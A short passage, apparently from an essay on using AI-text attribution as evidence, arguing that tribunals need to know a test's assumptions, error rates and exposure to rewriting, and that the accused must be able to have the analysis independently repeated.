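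Such guarantees would help only if their assumptions hold for the text in dispute. Radvand and colleagues' theorem covers sources that differ enough from the suspected model, and nobody can check whether an unknown source does. Before relying on an attribution, a tribunal would need to know which alternatives the test covered, how often it was wrong on similar texts, and whether someone might have rewritten the disputed text. The accused should also be able to have another expert repeat the analysis, which is impossible if the method or its reference outputs are secret.
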